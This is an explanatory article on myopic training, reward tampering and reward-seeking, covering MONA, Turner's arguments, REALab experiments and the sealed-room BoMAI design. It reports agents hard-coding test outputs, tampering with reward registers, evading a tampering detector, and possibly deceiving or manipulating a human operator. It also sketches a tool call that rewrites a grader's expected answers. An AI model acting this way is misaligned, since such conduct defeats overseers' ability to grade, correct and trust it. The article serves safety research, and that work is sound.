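MONA offers no protection against single-step hacks. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that this happened more under ordinary training than under MONA, and that the penalty for long programs limited it. The designers had to find that remedy separately. Designers also have to choose steps small enough to evaluate, which is difficult if one action can do a lot.

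Under Theorem 3.1, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain its actions before the overseer scores them. This would give the overseer more information but also make single-step hacking more likely.

Multi-step hacks can still happen with a short horizon, since legitimate work can bring the agent to the button. Farquhar and colleagues also construct a small decision problem in which looking further ahead lowers the total reward, from 91 for an agent that looks one step ahead to −91 for one that looks two steps ahead. They consider a hack that an agent stumbles upon much less dangerous than one that training searches for, but they could not prove that myopic training rules out any particular class of hacks.

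The method can also reduce performance. Suppose the approval for an action equals the future reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent then earns at least as much as the expert from every state, because it chooses the best next action assuming the expert plays from then on. It can therefore outperform a system that only imitates the expert. A move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would still be difficult or impossible to learn, because its value surprised the human experts who would have had to approve it.

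For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, whose hacks they thought developers could probably still detect and patch. They advised trying more monitoring first and using MONA only for much more capable systems, or where even a low rate of disguised failure would be unacceptable. Training chatbots on people's ratings of single replies already resembles MONA, since each reply is credited only with its own rating.

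### Ngo's objections and the replies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training had no clear safety benefit and a major drawback, which is that the overseer must predict what each action will lead to. In ordinary training, a person can wait to see how the recipient of an email responds and reward the result, but a myopic overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Training AlphaGo this way would have required someone who already understood how good each of its moves was.

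Farquhar and colleagues largely accept this drawback. A partial answer is that nobody can wait decades for the results of some plans, so somebody has to forecast them anyway. The choice is then between relying on the overseer's forecast and the agent's.

Ngo also argued that any behaviour that approval can encourage, ordinary rewards can encourage too. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in state s, and define a reward

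R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

An agent that maximises the discounted sum of R ranks its actions exactly as M does, because the subtracted term cancels the value of what comes next. In this sense, every myopic training scheme has a far-sighted equivalent. An agent trained on approval may also need to think about the distant future to predict what the overseer will approve of.

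The mathematics is correct, but a developer would not ordinarily use R as the reward. Both versions of the test-writing experiment had the same scores, and only the horizon determined whether the model learned to write trivial tests. To get the same result from ordinary training, the developer would have had to subtract the value of the next step from each reward, which would remove the incentive to set up later gains.

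The theorem on expert approval also supports Ngo's point. If the overseer could perfectly predict the observed reward and approved of whatever maximised it, a MONA agent would learn the same hacks as an ordinary one. MONA's safety depends on overseers who forecast what they would actually want, and who do not foresee and reward a hack by accident. Defenders of myopic training replied to Ngo that people are better at giving this kind of feedback than at writing reward functions. For example, an overseer watching the boat race would not have approved of a boat that kept turning in circles.

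Ngo agreed that the equivalence no longer holds if the agent can interfere with its training, because only a far-sighted agent would systematically seek out chances to do so. But Ngo doubted that this difference would matter much. With even basic precautions, an agent is unlikely to discover by accident how to rewrite its training code, so one that succeeded would probably have intended to. Ngo thought the priority was to prevent that intention from forming, and that a short horizon does little to help.

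In Ngo's example of an agent manipulating its overseer, the agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer scores each paragraph by imagining the finished book. The agent plans a bestseller full of pro-AI propaganda. If the overseer imagines the later chapters in enough detail, the propaganda in them may persuade the overseer to approve the opening paragraph, even though the agent hasn't written those chapters yet.

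This could happen only if the forecast were detailed enough to reproduce the manipulation, and Farquhar and colleagues ask overseers to judge whether a plan seems good without observing or simulating its results. Ngo anticipated this defence, arguing that an overseer who is training an agent to build a rocket must foresee which nuts and bolts it will need months later, and that anyone able to predict that could probably predict a persuasive argument too. If so, less detailed forecasts protect the overseer but limit what the agent can learn. The experiments do not settle whether Ngo is right, because neither the sorting problems nor the four-by-four grid required such detailed forecasts.

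In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith raises the related concern that training a model to pursue long-term results makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond a training episode, even if each episode is short. A MONA agent that learned to be useful over months could be such a model, even though it never received credit for anything beyond its next step.

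## The case that training on reward does not make an agent want reward

The calculations about the button assume an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected score. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not normally produce such an agent. In Turner's account, reward adjusts an agent's habits of thought, and the resulting agent need not value reward or even have a concept of it. If this is right, a myopic agent might not press the button even when pressing it would immediately raise its reward.

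Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. Turner claims that training does not produce such agents by default, and later limited this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the world. These methods include REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used successor.

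### What one update strengthens

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations the robot's network is running at the time, which are those for recognising rubbish and moving an arm. Nothing in the process creates thoughts about reward. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater".

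Some invented numbers show how an update works. Suppose the robot can bin the rubbish for a reward of 1, stand idle for 0, or press the reward button itself for 10. It keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, so that a higher score means a more likely action. After each action, REINFORCE compares the reward with a baseline, here 0.5, and changes the scores as follows:

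- action taken: learning rate × (reward − baseline) × (1 − its probability)
- every other action: −learning rate × (reward − baseline) × its probability

The table shows the effect of a single update, with a learning rate of 1, after two different actions.

| Action | Probability before | After binning rubbish once | After pressing the button once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the rubbish | 50% | 62.2% | 0.03% |
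| Stand idle | 49.9% | 37.7% | 0.03% |
| Press the button | 0.1% | 0.097% | 99.9% |

When the robot bins the rubbish, the update would be the same whether pressing the button would have given it a reward of 10 or a million. The update even makes pressing slightly less likely, because raising the probability of binning lowers the probability of every other action.

The last column contains the most direct reply to Turner. Once the robot has pressed the button, the same rule strengthens pressing, whatever led the robot to do it. The jump is large because the learning rate is high. At a rate of 0.1, one press would raise the probability of pressing from 0.1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, and any further increase would have to come from more presses.

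### Why high reward need not mean wanting reward

Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that pursue it. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people mostly pursue food, friendship and other things that used to go along with doing so. Training likewise selects for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things.

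Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a video game agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and often skipped the coin. It had learned to pursue something that had merely coincided with its reward. This supports Turner's general point, although the experiment did not give the agent a way to tamper with its reward.

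If two motives earn the same reward, the one that is more common at the start has the advantage. A simple model in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) makes this precise. Averaged over many attempts, the score for option i changes in proportion to

pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the option's probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. Let option 1 be working because the agent cares about the task, and option 2 working because it wants reward. If both earn r, the gap between their scores changes in proportion to

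(p₁ − p₂) × (r − r̄)

While r is above average, training pushes option 1 up more than option 2 whenever option 1 started out more common, so the ratio p₁/p₂ keeps growing. For example, if the starting probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, and both options earn a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0, the pushes are 0.14 and 0.07. Early in training, an agent that knows nothing of reward can hardly be motivated by it, so on this model training strengthens other motives first.

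The argument holds only if the two motives earn exactly the same reward, but real graders make mistakes. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider a coding agent whose reward depends partly on automated tests, some of which are incorrect. An agent that wants to write correct code fails the incorrect tests, while one that wants reward tries to pass them too. Training then favours wanting reward, by an amount that depends on how often the grader errs and whether the agent can tell when it does.

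### Goals about an abstract task

A related argument is that an agent has no reason to tamper with its reward if its goal concerns only the task. Suppose training has produced a program that is very good at winning at chess. The program is not myopic, since it may sacrifice a piece now to win 20 moves later. But its goal concerns only the pieces on the board, not the computer it runs on. Even if some odd pattern of activity in its network would corrupt the machine and record a win, the program would have no reason to produce that pattern, because doing so would not lead to checkmate.

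According to this argument, an agent's time horizon matters less than whether its goal concerns the process that produces its reward. A far-sighted chess program may be harmless, but a myopic agent that cares about the number in a particular register would change that number as soon as it could. An agent that cares only about rubbish being in the bin has no special reason to press the reward button.

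The argument is strongest for a program that receives only board positions and returns only moves, and weaker for a language model that plays chess by typing commands into a computer. Such a model was trained on a great deal of text about computers and may treat the game as a file it can edit.

Having an abstract goal also doesn't stop training from changing the agent. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* (2026), a post about how reward-seeking might emerge, distinguishes whether an agent plans ahead from whether it treats the grading process as something it can alter, two questions that people often confuse. An agent that does neither at first might still learn to tamper with the grading process after doing so by accident.

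### How much depends on exploration

Turner's view therefore relies heavily on agents not trying to tamper. Some learning algorithms provably reach the best possible policy, which will tamper if tampering yields the most reward. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every state and repeatedly passes value back to the states that lead there. Turner imagines an intensely rewarding drug on the far side of the world. After enough rounds, its value reaches the agent's current location, and the agent sets off to get it.

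Such proofs assume that the algorithm takes every state and action into account. A real robot that learned by trying everything at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner expects practical agents to explore much less and not to try tampering. If an agent might hit the button by chance early in training, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

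Turner argues that a capable agent will usually choose not to press its own reward button. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away can foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button, and that it would then put away less rubbish. It therefore leaves the button alone to protect its present goal. Turner thinks people who care about, say, their dogs usually avoid becoming addicts for the same reason.

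A myopic agent lacks this last defence, because it gives no weight to what it will want later and so has no reason to protect its future goals. It may still ignore the button because pressing it does not put any rubbish away now. But if it valued pressing the button and binning rubbish equally, it would have no reason to avoid the button, even though pressing it would change its goals. A short horizon therefore removes one of Turner's reasons for expecting restraint, leaving only the agent's lack of desire for reward.

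Geodesic's model also shows that a hack's rarity may only delay the agent in learning it. In one version, an agent can attempt its tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or use a hack that always earns 1. If the two are equally likely at the start, the agent learns the hack. If the hack starts out much rarer, the agent learns honest work first. But the average reward then settles near 0.8, so honest work earns almost no more than the average, while the hack earns 0.2 more. With enough training, the agent switches to the hack. When the model samples a limited number of attempts instead of averaging over all of them, some runs find the hack early and learn it even from a start that favours honest work.

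How long counts as "enough" depends on how likely the agent is to find the hack. Mallen and Shlegeris think many language models finish training without learning hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. That protection could weaken, since developers want their agents to get high reward even if the agents don't want it, and so look for training methods that make agents explore better.

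At the other extreme, tampering may be so easy that an agent can hardly avoid it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO to train agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents received up to 1 for finishing, plus a reward for relieving three artificial "needs", such as the need to see new places. In some runs, one of the seven actions reset all the needs to zero, which gave a reward of 0.75 at the start of an episode. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 runs with it. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20.

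These agents were not maximising their reward. Relief could never add up to more than 0.75 in an episode, because any later growth in the needs counted against it. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing reset once or twice and reaching the goal. The trained agents instead chose among their actions almost at random. When each press reduced their reward by 0.1, the agents returned to the task in every run of the first environment.

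The experiment gives some support to both sides. As Turner would expect, an algorithm meant to increase reward did not produce an agent that pursued it effectively. But an agent does not have to want reward for an easy way of tampering to ruin its training. (The discount factor was 0.99, so these agents were not myopic.)

### When training covers many tasks

An idea of reward might be useful to a system that learns thousands of jobs, even though a robot that learns only one may never need it. If a language model trains on both mazes and sonnets, knowing how to rhyme helps only with the sonnets. A habit of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it could help with both, so training would strengthen that habit twice as often. Turner acknowledged this possibility in the original essay, but noted that training on many tasks selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks.

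*Physics of RL* models this idea mathematically. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not, and the system can improve at both approaches. Practice on one task carries over to similar ones. In simulations, a wider variety of tasks made reasoning about reward more likely to become the dominant approach. The rarer this reasoning was at the start, the more variety it needed to become dominant, and the boundary between the two outcomes was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

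The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward works better on average from the start, that skill at it carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does, and that getting better at a task directly does not help an agent that reasons about reward. The post presents these as simplifications that still need testing on real language models. It also uses "reward" loosely. A system might think about what the grader wants, what will change its own parameters, or what number is stored in a particular part of memory, and these lead to quite different behaviour around a reward button.

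Mallen and Shlegeris argue similarly, but without equations, that whenever a system meets an unfamiliar task and can work out what would score well, training strengthens whatever general motive led it to act on that knowledge. But they also describe how a collection of narrower motives could persist. If developers use only a few grading methods, one motive for each may be enough, and a quick habit can take less computation than reasoning about reward every time.

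Language models also differ from Turner's robot because they have already learned about reinforcement learning from text before it begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the first update. The 2022 essay mentioned this difference but did not analyse it. Turner has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that puts reward above everything else.

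### Systems that select for reward directly

Some systems do aim at reward, or at a prediction of it, because their designers built them that way. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) gives two examples. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, searches possible continuations and favours moves with a high predicted chance of winning. Best-of-n sampling has a language model write several answers, scores them with a reward model (a network trained to imitate human ratings), and returns the one with the highest score.

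Best-of-n sampling is fully myopic because it makes only one choice. If the reward model mistakenly gives one of the answers a very high score, the procedure returns that answer even if nothing has ever reinforced it, so Turner's argument does not apply. AlphaZero and planners don't have to tamper, though, because AlphaZero's search covers only the game and designers can build planners to pursue something other than the observed reward.

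In the same discussion, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that even a simple policy-gradient algorithm can produce a system that pursues reward. If a machine's left lever gives a reward of 1 and its right lever gives nothing, a basic network that takes no input learns to pull the left lever. If the rewards are swapped after training stops, the network keeps pulling left forever, because it learned to perform an action rather than to seek reward.

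A second network has memory and sees a record of its past rewards, and the levers' rewards swap from time to time during training. After a swap, with its parameters now fixed, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches. In effect, it has learned to work out which lever is rewarded. The training algorithm was the same for both networks, but the second could see its rewards and had to keep up with changes in them.

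Each pull in this example earns its reward immediately, so the network could be entirely myopic. The example shows that Turner's conclusion does not follow from the choice of algorithm alone. The network might still not tamper, because it tracks payouts only from levers it has had to choose between. A language model that sees test results while working on many kinds of task is arguably closer to the second network than to the first.

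### Telling the two kinds of agent apart

An agent that wants reward and an agent that wants to do its task behave identically as long as doing the task is the best way to get reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that they may still behave very differently once deployed. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to separate the task from the reward, as in Turner's definition.

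An experimenter could test whether a myopic agent wants reward by showing it a button it has never pressed, making sure it understands what the button does, and varying how much reward the button gives. If binning rubbish gives a reward of 1, an agent that wants reward should ignore a button that gives 0.5 and press one that gives 10 at the first opportunity. An agent that only wants the rubbish in the bin should treat both buttons alike. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models by changing what a model believes its grader rewards.

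A far-sighted agent's refusal to press the button is harder to interpret. Mallen and Shlegeris describe tests in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something the developers do not want. A model that wants reward should accept, but one that wants lasting influence might refuse to avoid being retrained. A truly myopic agent would have no such reason to hide its motives. The experimenter would still have to switch off learning before offering the button, because otherwise the first press could create the habit the test is meant to detect.

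## How far a single action can reach

A myopic agent can gain by tampering only if a single action can corrupt its next score. Supporters and critics of short horizons disagree about how often that happens. Uesato and colleagues measured it in one setting by training several kinds of agent in REALab, a simulated environment that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering.

### A reward made of movable blocks

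REALab, unlike most simulations, has no protected channel for the reward. Every reward passes through a register, an object in the simulated world that stores a number. The main kind of register stores it as the distance along one axis between two blocks, a base block and an offset block. At each step, the system moves the offset block to record the new reward, the simulated physics runs forward, and the agent receives whatever distance then separates the blocks.

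An agent can push, carry or throw either block. If it shifts the offset block, only the next score is wrong, because the system then repositions that block. If it shifts the base block, every later score is wrong by the same amount, because the system places the offset block relative to the base's original position. A far-sighted agent gains more from moving the base block, while a myopic agent gains equally from moving either. Kumar and colleagues treat the blocks as a crude model of a human rater, who might misreport a preference once or come to hold a different one.

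### The Unlock Door task

The agent moves around a large room and collects small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which unlocks when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first. The agent never needs to touch the blocks.

Uesato and colleagues compared four main agent designs. The standard agent maximised discounted future rewards as it read them from the blocks. The secure agent received the true rewards directly. The myopic approval agents read an approval score from the blocks. The decoupled agents were also myopic, but they learned from scores for actions chosen independently of the ones they carried out, so an action could not inflate its own score. Both myopic designs came in two versions, one using Q-learning and one using a policy-gradient method based on PPO.

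The approval came from the trained secure agent's neural network. It measured how much more future reward the network predicted for an action than for the average action. The network was not designed to penalise tampering. It also scored the action at each of roughly 100 million steps, which no human overseer could do.

The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed from the true score by more than 10. They averaged results over 5,000 episodes with trained agents, using two training runs for each design except the standard agent, which had three. The table gives true returns, regardless of what the blocks showed.

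| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Percentage points above secure agent | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 72 | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 20 | 9.5 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 12 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 6 | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 0 | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 0 | 14.8 |

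The secure agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is probably the rate of accidental knocks. Above that baseline, the myopic agents tampered in 12 to 20 per cent of episodes, compared with 72 per cent for the standard agent.

The short horizon may not explain all of this improvement, because the myopic agents also received approval instead of reward. The comparison between myopic and decoupled agents is cleaner, since both had the same horizon and source of approval. Decoupling removed the whole 12-point excess with policy gradients but left 6 points with Q-learning. With Q-learning, the rate rose to 19 per cent when the experimenters omitted a correction for how often the agent asked about each action.

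The gap in tampering between the myopic agents and the baseline is probably real, even with only two training runs. Tampering rates differed between runs by less than 3 points for every design except the standard one, where they differed by 20. The policy-gradient agent lost little performance, since its return of 13.4 differed from the decoupled agent's 13.7 by no more than the normal variation between runs.

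### What the agents did

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The returns it observed were roughly 300 times as large as in the secure set-up, which probably made its training unstable.

The myopic agents gathered apples until their route took them near a block. They then picked it up, carried it or threw it, choosing each movement for its immediate effect on the score. In one episode, the agent threw a block and then finished the task. According to Uesato and colleagues, these agents tampered if and only if they came across a block while doing the intended task.

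The example of the button next door predicts this behaviour, but the rates depend on where the blocks are. In several experiments, Kumar and colleagues adjusted how hard tampering was by moving the blocks closer to the apples or further away. The figures of 18 and 26 per cent therefore apply to only one arrangement of the room.

In a separate test, Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. Distance offered no protection because any action could lead to any state, so the next action could always produce a corrupted score. They made the corruptions larger than the rewards. Myopic policy-gradient agents reached 80 per cent of the approver's true return in only 35 per cent of these problems.

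### Penalties for tampering

The experimenters also tried to deter the standard agent with a detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise tampering. The agent lost reward in proportion to the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that probability passed 50 per cent. The detector caught every episode that involved tampering when tested on a standard agent it had not seen before.

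An agent trained against the detector learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, earned a true return of only 1.2, and escaped detection in 46 per cent of all episodes.

Disapproval worked much better with myopic agents in a second task, Seek-Avoid, where agents collect some objects and avoid others. This time the network that supplied the approval had learned to avoid tampering, helped by a penalty based on the true scores. Both myopic agents tampered in 1 per cent of episodes, the same as the secure agent, while the standard agent tampered in 68 per cent. Agents tampered often here when the approval came from a network that had not learned to avoid tampering.

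The result supports the reply that an overseer can penalize tampering before it becomes attractive. But the penalty relied on perfect knowledge of when the scores were wrong, which a human overseer would not have. Uesato and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty may only have made tampering harder to discover.

### Agents that copied a demonstrator

Two other agents learned by imitation. One copied the actions of a demonstrator that played throughout training. The other, which used an algorithm called DAgger, chose its own actions 90 per cent of the time during training and learned what the demonstrator would have done in the same situations. Both tampered in 8 per cent of Unlock Door episodes and earned a return of 14.0.

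These agents received their demonstrations through a secure channel, so their low rates are not evidence that imitation resists tampering. When the demonstrations instead passed through the blocks, whose distance apart encoded the number of the action to copy, DAgger earned roughly half as much and the other agent about a quarter as much. If an agent accidentally knocked the base block, every later number was wrong and it learned the wrong actions. The same knock does little harm to an agent learning from approval, because it shifts all the scores equally.

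In principle, an imitation agent could jam the blocks in one position, so that the demonstrator always appeared to do the same thing and was easy to copy. Kumar and colleagues saw no sign of this. Their imitation agent gathered apples and ignored the blocks, even though it received its demonstrations through them.

### Larger actions

Actions in REALab are small movements, so distance protects the blocks from a myopic agent. As with the button next door, distance no longer protects them if the agent can order the whole trip with one instruction to a lower-level controller, which may plan ahead even though the agent does not.

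Uesato and colleagues point out that people would find it more natural to approve or reject a robot's destination than the individual commands to its motors. For this reason, they expect real systems that learn from approval to use high-level actions. But a single high-level action may be large enough to include tampering.

A language model that can run programs can do even more with a single action. In one tool call, it could run a script that finds the file containing its tests, replaces the expected answers and starts the grader. Treating each call as a separate step would not prevent this, because all of it happens within one call. Designers would instead have to restrict what a call can do, for example by keeping the tests on a machine that the model cannot write to.

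An action's reach also depends on how long the score takes to arrive. If a user rates an assistant immediately after each message, a message can affect the rating only through the user's first reaction. If the user gives the rating a week later, the message can also affect it by changing the user's habits or opinions during that week, even though the agent still takes only one action and its discount factor is still zero.

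### Feedback that lies close to the task

Tampering is harder to avoid when the task requires the agent to interact with the source of its feedback, as when an assistant has to talk to its supervisor. Kumar and colleagues point out that even a harmless change can affect an agent's feedback. For example, if an assistant enlarges the text on a user's screen, part of a satisfaction survey may become harder to notice.

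REALab probably understates this problem, since an agent can collect every apple without learning that the blocks move. An assistant that learns to predict a user's reactions gains knowledge that would also help it manipulate that user. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard REALab as an incomplete test. A method that fails there should cause concern, but one that succeeds may still fail in a real application.

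Later systems differ from these 2020 agents in both respects. A REALab agent had to discover the effect of moving a block by accident, whereas a language model may be able to read the code that grades it. A single command from a language model can also do more than a long series of movements in REALab. The tampering rates measured in REALab therefore cannot be used to estimate how often language models would tamper. The conditions under which the myopic agents tampered are a better guide. A coding agent may often meet those conditions, because its ordinary work involves opening and editing files near the ones that determine its grade.

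### Training on old data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains only on data collected beforehand, so its new actions cannot change the scores that people or programs have already recorded. Kumar and colleagues expect this to remove most or all opportunities for tampering, as long as the training really is offline. But they think that in practice developers will alternate between collecting data, training and deploying the agent, so the agent can influence the data for the next round.

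The logged scores may also be wrong. If an earlier agent inflated its score by moving a block and the log contains that score, training on the log will reinforce moving the block, even if the log is secure against later interference.

### A sealed room

Physical isolation limits what an agent's actions can affect before its reward is settled. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) develops this idea into a theoretical design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. BoMAI is "myopic" in a looser sense, because it maximises its total reward over an episode of many steps and ignores only what comes afterwards.

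The agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but this ends the episode and sets all its remaining rewards to zero before the door opens. By the time the agent's words can affect the outside world, its rewards for that episode are fixed, so it has nothing to gain from acquiring money, allies or computers outside.

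Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The agent plans with whichever model of the world it considers most probable, and it may not be able to learn from experience exactly what its reward is. The reward could be the number the operator types in one model and, in another, the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change later. Both models fit every past episode equally well if nobody has ever altered the memory. An agent that believed the second might persuade the operator to leave and set off some process that eventually changed the stored number.

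To make the agent favour the first kind of model, they gave it a bias against models that need a lot of memory to predict events during an episode. The initial weight of a model is proportional to

βˡ

where l is the number of memory cells it uses during the episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of those events as the episode unfolds. A model of the sealed room can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens, and so should need fewer cells. If the difference is ten cells, a β of 0.5 makes the simpler model 1,024 times as probable at the start, and a β of 0.1 makes it ten billion times as probable.

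The main safety theorem is that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that after some episode the agent always plans with a model in which the outside effects of its actions cannot change its current rewards. The proof does not establish when that episode occurs. For the period before it, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent would quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

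### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the true model of the world to be among those the agent considers. It also requires the agent's human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, to follow a policy the agent considers possible. These requirements make the design impossible to run, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. The room must be built to prevent tampering, and the proposed design puts the computer inside a wall where the operator cannot take it apart.

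A further assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) revised the bias to also penalise models with many internal states, since doubling the number of states adds as much memory as one more memory cell. They looked for evidence for the assumption in ten simulated control problems, using the width of a successful agent's neural network as a rough measure of memory. Successful agents generally had wider networks on larger problems, from 8 to 24 units for the three smallest to 400 or more for the largest.

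Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this support is thin. Two of the problems describe a walking robot with the same 24 variables, but the network for the harder one was four times as wide, so a problem's size does not determine how much memory it needs. The proof depends on the narrower claim that modelling a room and the world outside it takes more memory than modelling the room alone, and Cohen and colleagues found no existing data on that.

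The room must also keep information in. The 2019 design places the operator in a glass box, surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, with a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the computer's memory is erased and the installation explodes with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues assume that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes. They also consider whether someone could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

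### The person inside the room

No wall separates the agent from the operator. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), an online discussion of an early version, the researcher Wei Dai suggested that the agent would manipulate the operator's mind to maximize its reward if it could. Dai also imagined an operator asking the agent whether some symptoms needed emergency treatment. If they did, the agent would have reason to say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and end the agent's rewards.

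Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the agent would learn to give answers that look good to a person but may not be good. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it. They consider this tolerable because people could discover a bad answer later and improve the procedure, provided the agent had not gained power in the meantime.

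The agent might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it got a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This assumes the operator would recognise which actions to avoid. An operator the agent had deceived might unknowingly carry out a harmful plan, although the agent would gain no reward from the plan's success.

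The boxed agent's horizon covers a whole episode, so it could spend many messages winning the operator's trust before exploiting it. A horizon of one message would remove the incentive for that preparation, limiting the agent to what a single message could achieve. Cohen and colleagues would allow an automatic grader to replace the operator for tasks that a program can check. The agent would then have no person to persuade, but it could still exploit any grader fault that its printed text could trigger.

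## What one-step training reinforces

Designers can only choose the boxed agent's training method. They cannot directly set its horizon to one message, and myopic training may still produce an agent that acts for the sake of later steps. Whether the training signal is a reward or a loss also matters.

### Reward updates and loss updates

A policy gradient method such as REINFORCE gives an action the same credit for a score whether the action earned that score or produced it by tampering, as with the robot that pressed its own reward button.

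In supervised learning, a network produces an output and the training data supply a target, the answer it should have given. The algorithm calculates how the loss would change if the output moved slightly while the target stayed the same, so it ignores any influence the output has on the target. Developers first train language models this way, to predict existing text that the predictions cannot alter, and then train them further on rewards.

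A learner trained on a loss may therefore have as much to gain from tampering as one trained on reward, even though its updates do not push it to tamper. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call this a hidden incentive. An incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. This may be why REALab's imitation agents never jammed the blocks, although jamming them would have made the demonstrator easier to copy. The behaviour can still happen by accident when the incentive is hidden.

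### Forecasts that influence the outcome

Suppose a system publishes a forecast x, between 0 and 1, of the chance that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. A high forecast frightens customers, so the true chance of a run is

p = 0.1 + 0.8x

The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it does not. The expected loss is

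p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = 0.1 + 0.6x − 0.6x²

Retraining moves a supervised learner's forecast towards the observed frequency of outcomes. If the forecast starts at 0.9, runs happen 82 per cent of the time, so retraining moves it to 0.82. The chance of a run then falls to 75.6 per cent, and the next round moves the forecast to 0.756. The forecast's distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth in each round, so it converges to 0.5, where it matches the true chance of a run.

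A policy gradient treats the forecast as an action. It samples slightly different forecasts and reinforces those followed by a smaller error, even if the error was smaller because the forecast affected customers.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected squared error | Supervised update | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 | Up | Stays |
| 0.4 | 42% | 0.244 | Up | Down |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | Stays | Moves away after any nudge |
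| 0.6 | 58% | 0.244 | Down | Up |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 | Down | Stays |

The supervised learner settles on the forecast with the largest expected error. The policy gradient drives the forecast to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A forecast of 1 overstates the danger, because the run happens only 90 per cent of the time, but it makes the outcome easier to predict.

Performative prediction is the study of forecasts that affect what they forecast. In that field's terms, 0.5 is performatively stable, because retraining leaves it unchanged, while 0 and 1 are performatively optimal, because they have the lowest loss when the forecast's effect on the outcome is included. The forum post *IID vs Myopia* argues that one cannot define myopia as optimising an objective in the usual sense, and the supervised learner illustrates why. In every round it reduces its error against the outcomes it has seen, yet it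 ends at the forecast with the highest expected loss.

A discount factor of zero would not stop the policy gradient from reinforcing predictions that cause bank runs, because the run and the score occur in the same step. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a collection of arguments about how far-sighted behaviour could arise, distinguishes myopic systems, which ignore what happens after their training episode, from consequence-blind systems, which ignore the consequences of their own predictions.

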